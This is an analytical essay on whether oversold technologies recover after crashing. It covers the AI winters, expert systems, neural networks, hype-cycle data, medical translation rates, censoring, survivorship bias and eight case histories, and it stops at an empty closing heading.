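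Accounts of the first AI winter generally begin with the 1973 Lighthill report, which Britain's Science Research Council commissioned from the mathematician James Lighthill. According to Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's leading AI centre. Lighthill supported practical work on industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but opposed the ambitious attempt to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. British support for AI then supposedly collapsed, and funders elsewhere began to question AI research more closely.

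Haigh argues that this winter never happened. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, had an AI group with 1,241 members when the report came out. By mid-1978, during what were supposedly the worst years of the winter, the group had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so the growth of computing does not by itself explain the AI group's growth. Mentions of artificial intelligence in books also became more frequent throughout the 1970s. Haigh suspects that the legend comes from a few famous laboratories, whose staff wrote most of the memoirs. A military agency had paid for much of their work, but in 1973 Congress barred it from funding research without a direct military purpose.

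Society membership is a limited measure, because joining costs little and a student with a passing interest counts as much as the head of a laboratory. Haigh doesn't show that total funding held up, and he accepts that the leading laboratories may well have suffered, but his figures do rule out a general fall in the number of people interested in AI. So AI may have crashed in Britain and lost some funding at a few American universities, but it probably didn't crash as a whole. Neural network research did crash, but its decline began several years before Lighthill wrote.

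### Expert systems and the real winter

The second winter, which nobody seriously disputes, followed the boom in expert systems. The best known was Digital Equipment Corporation's. To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down the specialist's reasoning as rules, ran the program on test cases, and went back to ask about its mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading promoter of these systems, claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could perform as well as a highly skilled professional.

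Fear of Japanese competition brought in public money. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that without massive public investment in expert systems, the United States would lose its lead in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain and Europe started programmes of their own. The American military began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, with self-driving vehicles as one of its test cases.

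At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for AI in which the military programme collapsed, the Fifth Generation project and every start-up failed, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said some people called this the "AI winter". He thought it unlikely, but Haigh finds that much the same thing had happened by the end of the decade. The military gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986 and reached its lowest point in about 1999.

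Expert systems failed largely because they were expensive to maintain. Companies bought them to replace scarce experts but then needed new experts to maintain the rules. By 1989 Digital Equipment had 59 technical staff maintaining its rules, which few other companies could afford. IEEE Spectrum adds that the programs needed specialised hardware, which could not compete with cheap desktop computers.

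The method partly survived. In the 1990s, companies sold much the same thing under the name "business logic", and rules of this kind also became important in network security, though nobody now expects a few hundred of them to replace a doctor.

### Which technology recovered

Neural networks and symbolic AI did well and badly at different times:

| Period | Neural networks | Symbolic AI |
|---|---|---|
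| 1958 to mid-1960s | heavy promotion, many groups | growth, with generous military funding |
| Late 1960s to 1985 | crash | growth, then the expert-system boom |
| 1986 to mid-1990s | revival and check reading | crash |
| Late 1990s to 2011 | out of fashion | in use, often under other names |
| Since 2012 | boom | mostly a supporting role |

Neural networks were becoming popular again just as the AI winter began, but largely outside the field of AI. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and many other researchers worked in engineering departments and called their subject pattern recognition or machine learning. In 2011 the organiser of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists to help choose its papers, and few were interested.

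In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh compares AI to a brand that has outlived the products it first sold. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the name meant symbolic AI. Since the success of AlexNet, it has mostly meant neural networks, including work by researchers who had once avoided the term. Saying that "AI recovered" is therefore misleading, much like saying that nanotechnology recovered because fat particles delivered the covid vaccines. Neural networks recovered and took over the name, while symbolic AI mostly did not recover.

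One could argue, with some truth, that AI is a goal and that the field reached much of it by trying one method after another. Symbolic techniques are also still in use, and IEEE Spectrum describes a robotic hand that solved a Rubik's cube by combining them with neural networks. But if AI is judged as a goal, its history gives less reason for confidence in any particular method, because the leading one in 1985 turned out to be wrong. The AI field also deserves little credit for keeping neural networks alive, since they survived mainly in other departments.

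Neural networks recovered twice, for different reasons. The 1986 recovery needed a new idea, because no amount of money or hardware could make a single layer of weights learn the exclusive-or function. The 2012 recovery mainly needed more data and faster chips. Only the second shows that an existing method can go from disappointing to excellent largely by getting bigger.

### How far the sceptics were right

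In a comment on the Understanding AI article, a reader argues that the conventional scepticism about neural networks had been correct, because the parts of AlexNet did not work separately, only in combination.

This is a good defence of what sceptics said about the networks that existed at the time. In the 1990s LeCun could not have trained a network the size of AlexNet, because no chip was fast enough and nobody had enough labelled pictures. But it hardly justifies what many sceptics expected to happen next. Minsky and Papert had written that greater size seldom helped perceptrons much, and Li's colleagues doubted that more pictures would help. Those predictions about larger networks and more data were wrong for networks with many layers.

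It's less clear whether neural networks could have succeeded much earlier. In the discussion of Yuxi Liu's essay *The Perceptron Controversy*, one participant suggests that 1960s hardware could have trained networks with about 20,000 weights, roughly the size of some that impressed people in the 1990s. One of these was a backgammon program whose training took about 20 trillion arithmetic operations. The participant estimates that $10,000 worth of hardware in 1970 could have done this in about a day, but that assumes a dollar bought a million operations a second, which is far too optimistic. One of the fastest computers then on sale cost about $5 million and managed roughly ten million operations a second, so the training would have taken it more than three weeks. A computer engineer in the same discussion objects that building special circuits would also have been too expensive. Discovering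 backpropagation earlier might have led to interesting demonstrations in the 1970s, but probably not to an industry.

Few prominent critics are on record saying that neural networks would *never* work. Minsky and Papert came closest, but they presented their view of networks with many layers as a guess that others should test. They also wrote that they favoured machines that learn. Still, a generation of AI textbooks treated the question as settled, which makes neural networks the best of the three examples of a technology that experts wrote off.

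Critics of the 1958 perceptron correctly argued that a single layer of adjustable weights can't compute exclusive or, a limit that still holds. But they misjudged the addition of more layers, which later made neural networks work.

People who doubted that neural networks would work soon were right for a long time. Rosenblatt had suggested that the next stage would take two to ten years, but check reading came 38 years later and AlexNet 54 years later. Scepticism about timing held up less well after 1986. Papert dismissed practical applications in 1988, and eight years later banks were using neural networks to read checks. Someone who predicted in 2011 that neural networks would not soon transform image recognition could cite two years of contest results, but was wrong within a year.

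Critics were right that the promises of 1958 were exaggerated, but the promises were less exaggerated than critics might have expected. Neural networks now read handwriting, obey spoken commands, translate and write abstracts, as Rosenblatt predicted. But they do not reproduce themselves on an assembly line, and few researchers think they are conscious. Even Minsky and Papert, the best-known critics, wrote that the "solemn experts" who complained about exaggerated claims had, on balance, been more wrong than the enthusiasts.

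The critics' advice about funding was partly sound. In the late 1960s there was a reasonable case against paying dozens of groups to build perceptrons that all had the same limitation. But paying a few people to keep looking for a way to train hidden layers would have cost little, and much of the money went instead to symbolic AI, which later crashed too.

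## How often oversold technologies recover

Gene therapy and neural networks both crashed and later worked, but few people have tried to count how often that happens. Some have tracked the technologies on Gartner's charts, and others have tracked promising results in medicine. Their estimates range from about 1% to 40%.

### The Economist's estimate

The closest figure for how often oversold technologies recover comes from *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024). Using Gartner's charts, it estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that become disappointments never recover. Many other technologies come into wide use without going through this cycle.

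These two figures imply a third. A technology that completes the cycle must enter the trough and then recover, so

share completing the cycle = share entering the trough × share of those that recover.

If 20% of technologies complete the cycle and 40% of those that enter the trough recover, then half of all technologies enter the trough (0.2 ÷ 0.4). Out of 100 technologies, about 50 enter the trough, and 20 of those recover while 30 do not. The other 50 either catch on smoothly or fade before disappointment sets in. These inputs are rough. If the true figures are 15% to 25% for the whole cycle and 35% to 45% for recovery, the share entering the trough could be anywhere from a third to about 70%.

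A recovery rate of 40% is high enough to show that a crash doesn't prove a technology will fail. Whether the rate is low depends on how often the other 50 technologies succeed. If 80% of them do, the overall success rate is 60%, and learning that a technology has entered the trough lowers its estimated chance of success to 40%. If only 40% of the others succeed, the trough makes no difference. If 20% do, falling into the trough is a good sign, because it raises the estimated chance from 30% to 40%. This is plausible because a technology has to attract attention before it can disappoint people, and many obscure ones disappear unnoticed. The Economist's two figures can't show which of these cases is right.

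The estimate also relies on Gartner analysts' judgment that a technology has entered the trough, which is a looser test than a measured fall in funding, researchers or reputation. The charts cover mostly software and electronics, where a second attempt is fairly cheap, so the recovery rate could be quite different for medicines or power stations.

Business advisers cite a lower number. Dahlen (2025), in *The Peak of Inflated Expectations is not the finish line*, says that 31% of technologies at the peak ever reach mainstream use, after an average wait of seven years or more. Dahlen gives no source or method, so the figure deserves little weight.

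### Whether technologies follow the curve

The Economist's estimate depends on the accuracy of Gartner's charts, which the investor Michael Mullany examined in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), reprinted in part by Machine Learning Times. He reviewed every chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016, covering more than 200 technologies. Only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, appeared early and then moved through the stages roughly as the curve predicts. Most of the important technologies that people adopted in those years did not appear on the charts at an early stage.

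Mullany concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle" (quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*). He thinks people believe in the curve because they remember that the technologies they use now were once overhyped, and assume this is how technologies normally develop.

Mullany's review is one investor's reading of the charts, and deciding what became of each technology takes judgement. Three entries on Gartner's first chart, from 1995, show why. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that people stopped talking about it. Emergent computing disappeared. Speech recognition looked nearly finished but took decades more. A technology can leave the charts because it failed or because it became ordinary, so counting every disappearance as a failure makes the recovery rate look too low.

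Academic researchers have found similar problems. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the curve in Gartner's own technology databases and found the company's reports inconsistent. They suggest treating peak, disappointment and recovery as a pattern that may or may not appear as a technology spreads. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors and concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot". A literature review by Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues, *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?* (2025), found some benefits in the model but also faults in its method and in how Gartner gathers information.

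It isn't clear what the height of the hype cycle curve measures. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, point out that it may stand for people's expectations or for a technology's visibility. Researchers looking for the curve have used patents, press coverage and web searches, which needn't rise and fall together. Shi and Herniman also cite a study that supports the curve, in which Alkemade and Suurs analysed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of a hype cycle for all three fuels they studied. So waves of enthusiasm and disappointment do occur, but the model's assumption that a recovery follows is weak.

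Renewed enthusiasm for a technology may also be poor evidence that it has improved. *Modeling Hype* simulates how expectations, media attention, investment and technical progress interact, and produces the familiar overshoot, but it acknowledges that the real-world evidence "remains mixed". Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) go further in *Mirage of maturity*, arguing that social dynamics alone can generate the whole hype curve, including the recovery, whatever the state of the technology.

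### Promises in medicine

Medical researchers have kept better records of whether promised advances work out. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six major science journals and found 101 articles that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They then checked what had become of each by October 2002.

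| Stage reached by October 2002 | Promises | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% |
| Licensed for use in patients | 5 | 5% |
| Used extensively | 1 | 1% |

Researchers dropped most of these ideas without a proper test, since 74 of the 101 promises never led to a published randomised trial. They may not have dropped the worst ones. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a study of 1,026 stroke treatments, in which those that went on to human tests had reduced brain damage in animals about as much as those that did not. Industry involvement also made a promise much more likely to reach patients. The 5% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often such promises deliver, but it probably understates how many of the ideas could have worked.

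If a promise had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years, it seldom led to one later. Successes after decades of neglect, such as mRNA vaccines, are probably unusual.

Waters and Prasad (2021), in *How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?*, did a similar count for cancer. They searched for articles from 1999 to 2009 that mentioned cancer along with "highly promising", "groundbreaking", "landmark" or "breakthrough", and kept those about treatments or prevention still at an experimental stage. The search produced 88 articles making 70 distinct claims. By June 2020, doctors had adopted treatments based on 12 of the 70 claims, or 17%.

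This count overstates how often early promises come true, because some of the predictions were safe. Seventeen of the 88 articles concerned treatments that doctors later adopted, but eight of those articles appeared less than two and a half years before approval. One praised the drug imatinib for a tumour of the digestive tract in the same year that American regulators approved it for that use. That was a far safer prediction than Rosenblatt's for the perceptron.

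Some of the matches between articles and treatments are also loose. Waters and Prasad treated a 2003 article on vectors for cancer gene therapy as fulfilled by T-VEC, a modified herpes virus that regulators approved for melanoma twelve years later. Many of the adopted treatments were also modest for "breakthroughs". Only 8 of the 88 articles led to a treatment that had been shown to lengthen life, by a median of 2.8 months.

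Waters and Prasad are harsh in one respect, though. They describe the other 58 claims as having failed to show that the treatments work in patients, but these would include treatments that nobody tested properly.

A writer at Gizmodo got a similar result from a much smaller sample. Ten years after *Scientific American* listed the advances of 2005, only 2 of the 16 medical discoveries on the list had led to a drug or hospital procedure. The top item, a stem cell breakthrough, had turned out to be a fraud.

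These medical counts all track promising findings, most of which never had a public crash. Few of the 101 findings from around 1980 ever had much money, staff or fame to lose. The counts are good evidence that a newly announced treatment will probably not reach patients, but much weaker evidence about whether a field that has already crashed will recover. Such a field may do better than a new finding because it has trained people and years of data, or worse because its main idea has already failed in public.

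Nor do the medical counts show that hype is a bad sign, because they include no matching group of cautious articles.

### What counts as one technology

Much of the gap between 5% and 40% may come from counting things of different sizes. Each of the 101 promises rested on a particular finding, while gene therapy is a whole field with many vectors and hundreds of target diseases. It counts as a recovery once a few of its treatments work.

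A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that every approach within a field has only a 5% chance of working, and that each succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* approaches works is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each approach has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 5% for one approach, 64% for twenty and 92% for fifty. Real approaches tend to fail together, as gene therapies did in the 1990s when every available vector was inadequate, so the chance rises more slowly than these figures suggest. But a broad field will still usually have a better record than the methods inside it. A sceptic could be right about expert systems and still be wrong about "AI", so readers can't interpret a recovery rate without knowing what counted as one case.

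### Counts that stop too early

Any count of how many oversold technologies recovered has to stop at some date, and a technology that hasn't delivered by then counts as a failure even if it succeeds a year later. Statisticians call this problem censoring. For example, the first approved gene therapy trial for an inherited disease began in 1990, and the first American licence for such a treatment came in 2017. Someone counting American licences in 2015, 25 years after the trial began, would have recorded gene therapy for inherited disease as a failure.

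Experts in the field had the same difficulty. Ledley, McNamee and colleagues (2013), in *Why commercialization of gene therapy stalled*, tallied more than 35,000 papers, 1,800 clinical trials and $4.3 billion of investment in gene therapy companies. They thought the technology had matured steadily since the 1980s, but it had produced almost no products to sell. European regulators had licensed Glybera in 2012, so a count in 2013 would also have depended on whether that drug, which went on to reach one paying patient, was a success. Luxturna was licensed in 2017.

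Researchers can correct for censoring if they know when each technology crashed. Suppose ten technologies crashed thirty years ago and another ten crashed five years ago. Of the older ten, one recovered within five years and four more later. Of the newer ten, one has recovered so far. A plain count gives 6 recoveries out of 20, or 30%.

The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to study survival, counts each case only for the years in which someone could have seen it recover. All twenty technologies have had at least five years, and two recovered within five years, so 90% had not. After that, only the nine older technologies that had not yet recovered provide information. Four of them later recovered and five did not. The share that recovered within thirty years is therefore 1 − (0.9 × 5/9), or 50%. This assumes that the newer technologies will recover at the same rate as the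 older ones did.

Limited follow-up affects The Economist's estimate more than the medical counts. A technology that entered Gartner's trough in 2022 had only two years to recover before the article came out, so the true share that never recover is probably below six in ten. In the cancer study, half of the adopted treatments were adopted within 4.4 years and the slowest took 12.1, while the median follow-up was 15 years. A few more may still succeed, but probably too few to change the result much.

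Verdicts on famous technologies can change quickly. In 2019 Jeffrey Funk, who studies the economics of new technologies, listed solar cells, electric cars and AI among the technologies he considered overhyped (*What's Behind Technological Hype?*, Issues in Science and Technology). He pointed out that Tesla had lost huge sums for years and that electric cars still had a modest share of the market. Tesla made its first annual profit in 2020, and by 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric.

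Other technologies on Funk's list seem to have changed little since then. The National Science Foundation had forecast in 2001 that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion by 2015, but the market for its most heavily promoted materials, graphene and carbon nanotubes, was below $5 billion. Nuclear fusion had received more than $30 billion from the American government without generating any electricity for consumers. Censoring means a late success is always possible, but it doesn't make one likely. If every failure is treated as unfinished, the claim that oversold technologies eventually recover can't be disproved.

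A technology that counts as a success can also fail later. In 1986, when Digital Equipment's expert system was saving the company millions of dollars a year, someone counting would have listed expert systems as a success, but the boom ended a few years later.

### "Never" and "not within twenty years"

Sceptics are right much more often when they set a time limit on their predictions. In the three case histories, whether they were right also depends on when they made them.

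| Technology | Sceptic speaks in | Delivery | Wait | "Not within twenty years" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy | 1990, first approved trial | 2017, Luxturna | 27 years | right |
| Gene therapy | 1999, Gelsinger's death | 2017, Luxturna | 18 years | wrong |
| mRNA vaccines | 1990, injections into mice | 2020, covid vaccines | 30 years | right |
| Neural networks | 1958, perceptron article | 1996, check reading | 38 years | right |
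| Neural networks | 1969, *Perceptrons* | 1996, check reading | 27 years | right |

All five technologies in the table eventually worked, but a sceptic who predicted that they wouldn't within twenty years would have been right about four of them. People cite these technologies because they worked in the end, so the table can't be used to estimate how often oversold technologies recover.

Every article in the cancer study had more than ten years of follow-up, so the study gives complete counts for limits of five and ten years. Nine of the 88 articles were about treatments that doctors adopted within five years, and 14 were about treatments they adopted within ten. Someone who predicted "not within five years" for every article would have been wrong about 10% of the time, and "not within ten years" would have been wrong about 16% of the time.

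Forecasts with deadlines have done better in some fields than in others. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reviewed the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* and judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications correct, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. These were two men's predictions, and few of the innovations had crashed beforehand, but the difference between fields is a reason not to assume that a rate found in medicine also holds in computing.

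### Counting technologies and weighing them

All these counts give a minor gadget the same weight as a major vaccine. Suppose ten technologies crash. Eight never deliver, one becomes a $1 billion product, and one becomes a $1 trillion industry. A sceptic who dismisses all ten is right 80% of the time but misses all the value. Value is the better measure for an investor who can afford to back all ten, while the count is better for someone who only wants to know whether a particular technology will work.

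Weighting technologies by importance doesn't necessarily favour hyped ones, since Mullany found that most of the important technologies were missing from Gartner's charts when they were new. Weighting also requires knowing how important a technology will become, which is usually what people are arguing about.

Financial value can be misleading too. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch follow the shares of the Radio Corporation of America, the leading American radio company of the 1920s. The price rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Even allowing for dividends, investors who bought at the peak did not get their money back until the 1960s, and by then the company earned most of its income from television. Someone judging radio by the share price would record a crash and a thirty-year recovery, even though the technology worked throughout.

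Goldfarb and Kirsch's list of fifty-eight technologies includes both ones that set off a speculative bubble and ones that did not, so it has the comparison group that the medical counts lack. A similar list of technologies that did and didn't crash, tracking their funding and staff over several decades, would come much closer to settling how much weight to give a crash.

### How often each kind of sceptic was wrong

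The counts cover only some of the doubts sceptics raise. For the claim that a technology will never work, they give minimum rates of recovery, because later successes can only raise those rates. Most of the medical promises concerned particular treatments, so they are also the closest record of how doubts about a particular method turned out. No count measures exaggeration directly, and the best available substitute is how often a promised treatment came into extensive use, a stricter test than whether it worked at all. Judging sceptics' advice about funding would require knowing what else the money could have achieved, which none of the counts estimates.

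| What the sceptic said | How often wrong about technologies in Gartner's trough | How often wrong about medical promises |
|---|---|---|
| It will never work | about 40%, from The Economist | 5% in Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues; 17% in Waters and Prasad |
| This method will not work | no figure | roughly as above |
| It will not work soon | no figure | 10% for five years and 16% for ten, from Waters and Prasad |
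| The promises are exaggerated | no figure | no direct figure; 1% came into extensive use in Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues |
| The work is not worth funding now | no figure | no figure |

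## Recoveries compared with technologies that stayed down

Gene therapy, mRNA vaccines and neural networks are easy to cite because they worked. Companies advertise them, journalists profile their inventors, and work on two of the three has won Nobel Prizes. Far fewer people discuss a blood substitute that raised the death rate. The main objection to using these three cases to answer AI sceptics is that people picked them knowing they had worked.

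### Survivorship bias

Statisticians call this problem survivorship bias, the error of judging from successes because the failures have dropped out of sight. Visitors to an old town, for example, may conclude that builders three centuries ago did better work than builders do now, because the badly built houses fell down long ago and visitors can't tell from the remaining ones how many there were.

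If 60 of 100 crashed technologies later worked, a speaker could easily find three good examples of recovery. The speaker could still find three if only 5 had later worked. The talk would sound equally convincing either way, so the audience couldn't use it to estimate how often crashed technologies recover.

People who reject a scientific consensus often make a cruder version of the mistake by comparing themselves to Galileo. They argue that because experts dismissed Galileo and he was right, they must be right too when experts dismiss them. *They laughed at Galileo* (2008), a post on a University of Richmond blog, objects that modern scientists almost never dismiss an idea that turns out to be right. The writer can think of only one possible example, Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move. Physicists took Einstein seriously almost at once. The post may overstate its case a little,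 given how AI textbooks once treated neural networks, but the histories of gene therapy and mRNA also contain fewer experts saying "never" than people tend to remember.

The post's other objection would hold even if experts often dismissed good ideas. Most ideas that people laugh at are bad, and as the astronomer Carl Sagan pointed out, people also laughed at Bozo the Clown. The astrophysicist Mario Livio told Scientific American that Galileo was right because of the evidence, not because he was outnumbered. The reply to the AI sceptic is more careful when it claims only that past failure should count for little, but it becomes the Galileo argument when it treats the failure as a promising sign.

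### The argument over Ord and Yudkowsky's examples

A similar problem came up in a 2020 online debate about experts who had been wrong about technology. In *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord had warned readers not to rely too heavily on eminent scientists who call a technology impossible or very distant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had made a similar argument in an earlier essay. Both used the same few stories, and Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, asked how much those stories proved.

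In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". Ord writes that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning, but adds in a footnote that the exact timing is disputed and that Rutherford's remark had annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to do it. Rutherford may have been trying to draw attention away from a possible weapon.

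Enrico Fermi told Leo Szilard in 1939 that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". When a colleague asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said 10%. Within a few years he was running the first nuclear reactor. If a forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten should happen, so a single surprise doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong.

In the last story, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. The source is a speech Wright gave in 1908, when the story made their achievement sound more remarkable. Aird suggests that Wright may have misremembered or only been venting his frustration on a bad day.

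Some readers thought Aird was too generous to the experts. One commenter argued that if a scientist's dismissal can provoke the discovery that refutes it, technology is even harder to predict than Ord and Yudkowsky had said. Another pointed out that Fermi still thought a chain reaction more likely to be impossible than not, and that anyone who heard only the words "remote possibility" would have been misled. These are good answers, because the stories show that leading experts can be badly wrong, or badly mislead people, shortly before a breakthrough.

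They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, which is the best point in *Failures in technology forecasting*. Suppose experts have publicly made 1,000 forecasts that some technology is impossible or far off. If 99% of the forecasts were right, 10 were wrong, and if only 1% were right, 990 were wrong. A writer looking for a handful of embarrassing mistakes would find them in either case. Because finding them is about equally likely either way, the rule for updating odds given earlier implies that it should barely change anyone's mind about which case is true.

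One commenter offered a partial way round this. If history contains only about 100 really important inventions, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2% of important inventions took nearly everyone by surprise, even if someone cherry-picked those two. A minimum like this is enough for some purposes, but calculating it requires knowing the size of the whole group, and nobody has a complete list of technologies that crashed.

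Another commenter defended small samples, arguing that someone who has no idea what a sweet weighs learns a lot by weighing one from the packet. Aird agreed, and said that how the cases were chosen mattered more than their number. Weighing one sweet works because the person didn't search the packet for the heaviest.

### What a few cases can prove

The three famous cases still refute the claim that crashed fields never recover. One real recovery is enough to disprove a claim about every crashed field, however people came to hear of that recovery. Gene therapy and neural networks both crashed and later recovered, so a sceptic can't conclude that AI must fail just because it has failed before.

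But hardly any sceptic says that. The argument Muehlhauser kept meeting was that today's projections are *probably* too optimistic. Three successes can't refute a claim about probability. Assessing it would require a list of technologies compiled without first checking whether they had worked.

### Eight technologies that crashed

A fairer comparison chooses cases without regard to whether they recovered. Here, an approach qualifies if it crashed publicly between about 1965 and 2005. The closing date gives every case at least twenty years to recover, which reduces the risk of counting a slow recovery as a failure. Four of the eight approaches below come from medicine and four from computing and energy. Gene therapy and neural networks also qualify, but they may have been chosen as examples because they recovered, so the count excludes them.

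**Monoclonal antibodies.** The immune system makes antibodies, proteins that each stick to one target, and in the 1980s companies tried to turn them into drugs. *Progress and setbacks* (Kapoor and Klueter, 2020) reports that 15 of the 16 main candidates failed at the start of the 1990s because they did too little for patients. European regulators approved Centoxin, a treatment for sepsis, in 1991, but its maker, Centocor, withdrew it after unexpectedly many patients in some groups died. Centocor won approval for another antibody, ReoPro, in 1994. Regulators have now licensed more than a hundred antibody drugs, including Keytruda, the cancer drug that Moderna and Merck combined with their vaccine.

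**Antisense drugs** are short strands resembling DNA that attach to a cell's messenger RNA and change or block the protein it would produce. In 2003 and 2004, regulators or the drugs' own developers were not convinced by the two leading cancer candidates, Affinitak and Genasense, and the large companies behind them pulled out. In 2016 American regulators licensed an antisense drug called Spinraza for spinal muscular atrophy, which Zolgensma also treats. Spinraza earns well over $1 billion a year. About ten antisense drugs are now on sale, nearly all for rare diseases and none for cancer.

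Haemoglobin carries oxygen in red blood cells, and companies hoped to sell a purified form as a blood substitute for ambulances and battlefields, where donated blood is scarce. In 1998 Baxter stopped a trial in badly injured patients after 24 of the 52 who received its product died, compared with 8 of the 46 who received saline. Later products also disappointed, and by 2008 the combined results of sixteen trials pointed to a 30% higher risk of death. South Africa licensed one product in 2001, but neither the United States nor the European Union has licensed any for human use.

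**Animal-to-human transplants.** In the 1990s researchers bred pigs with human genes to try to end the shortage of donor organs. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) describes how the Swiss drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from Imutran, the leading British firm, almost overnight, just when leaked reports claimed that Imutran had concealed poor results. Surgeons began putting gene-edited pig organs into living patients in 2022, and one man kept a pig kidney for about nine months in 2025. Formal trials have started, but no regulator has licensed an animal organ for transplant.

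In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating a few dozen Russian sentences, and predicted that machine translation might be largely solved in three to five years. In 1966 a committee known as ALPAC told the American government that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most of the funding stopped. Free online services now translate between more than 200 languages in seconds, though people still check machine translations of contracts and translate most novels themselves.

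**Speech recognition.** John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had chaired ALPAC, also attacked this field in a 1969 letter, comparing its appeal to that of turning water into petrol or going to the moon. Bell Labs stopped its work for a time, and in 1976 the American military ended a $15 million programme. Dictation software went on sale to consumers in the 1990s, phones began taking spoken commands in 2011, and computers now transcribe clear speech about as well as people do.

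**Virtual reality.** In the early 1990s, promoters predicted that headsets surrounding the wearer with a computer-generated scene would transform entertainment. Nintendo launched its Virtual Boy in 1995 and dropped it within a year, and Virtuality, which made arcade machines, went bankrupt in 1997. Facebook bought the headset maker Oculus for $2 billion in 2014. Millions of people now own a headset, mostly for games, and some surgeons and soldiers train with one. But Meta, Facebook's parent company, has lost more than $70 billion since 2021 on the division that makes its headsets, and few people use virtual reality for work or everyday conversation.

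**Stationary fuel cells.** A fuel cell makes electricity from hydrogen or natural gas without burning it, and around 2000 energy companies expected to put one in the basement of every house. A leading German newspaper ran 120 articles on fuel cells in 2001, compared with 170 on the death of Princess Diana four years earlier. Expectations then fell sharply. Siemens, for example, gave up a large demonstration plant in 2002 because nobody made the small gas turbine it needed. Japan has since installed about half a million home units, though its government had wanted 1.4 million by 2020. Data centres buy larger units when they can't get a grid connection quickly enough.

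| Technology | Crash | Position in 2026 | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monoclonal antibodies | 1989–1992 | more than 100 licensed drugs | yes |
| Antisense drugs | 2003–2004 | about ten drugs on sale | yes |
| Machine translation | 1966 | everyday use | yes |
| Speech recognition | 1969 | everyday use | yes |
| Virtual reality | 1995–1997 | games and some training | doubtful |
| Stationary fuel cells | 2001–2002 | real but small market | doubtful |
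| Animal-to-human transplants | about 2000 | in trials | not yet |
| Haemoglobin blood substitutes | 1998 | one licence, in South Africa | no |

Four of the eight technologies clearly recovered, or six if the two doubtful cases are included. Virtual reality is doubtful because it works but falls far short of what its promoters described. Stationary fuel cells are doubtful because they may never have crashed. Press coverage fell and investors lost money, but research and development continued much as before, and a drop in publicity does not count as a crash. If fuel cells are excluded, four of the seven clearly recovered.

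Clear recoveries in four of the eight cases exceed the 40% implied by The Economist's figures, but the difference means very little. Even if the eight were a random sample, four successes would be compatible with a true recovery rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The rule fixed the dates, but the technologies were not chosen at random, because nobody has a full list to draw from and those still discussed are more likely to come to mind. Expert systems would also qualify, as would cold fusion, which collapsed in 1989 when other laboratories could not repeat the original experiment. Adding both would make it four clear recoveries out of ten.

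The recoveries are also less independent than they look. Machine translation and speech recognition both recovered because researchers stopped writing rules by hand and let computers learn from large numbers of examples, using ever faster chips. Neural networks recovered for largely the same reasons, so counting all three as separate recoveries partly counts one event three times.

In all four recoveries, the version that finally worked differed from the one that had crashed. Most of the early antibodies came from mice, and patients' immune systems attacked them, so later drugs replaced most or all of the mouse protein with human protein. Spinraza uses a sturdier chemistry than the cancer drugs that failed. The hand-written grammar rules of 1966 have almost vanished from translation software. Critics who had said only that the existing method wouldn't work were therefore largely right, even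 in the fields that recovered.

Kapoor and Klueter write that technologies commonly succeed after a setback, and cite antibodies, biogas and the machines that print computer chips. They add that some setbacks are fatal and that giving up may then be sensible. But historians are more likely to study the setbacks of technologies that people still use, so examples from their work have much the same survivorship bias as the three famous cases.

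### Telling the groups apart at the low point

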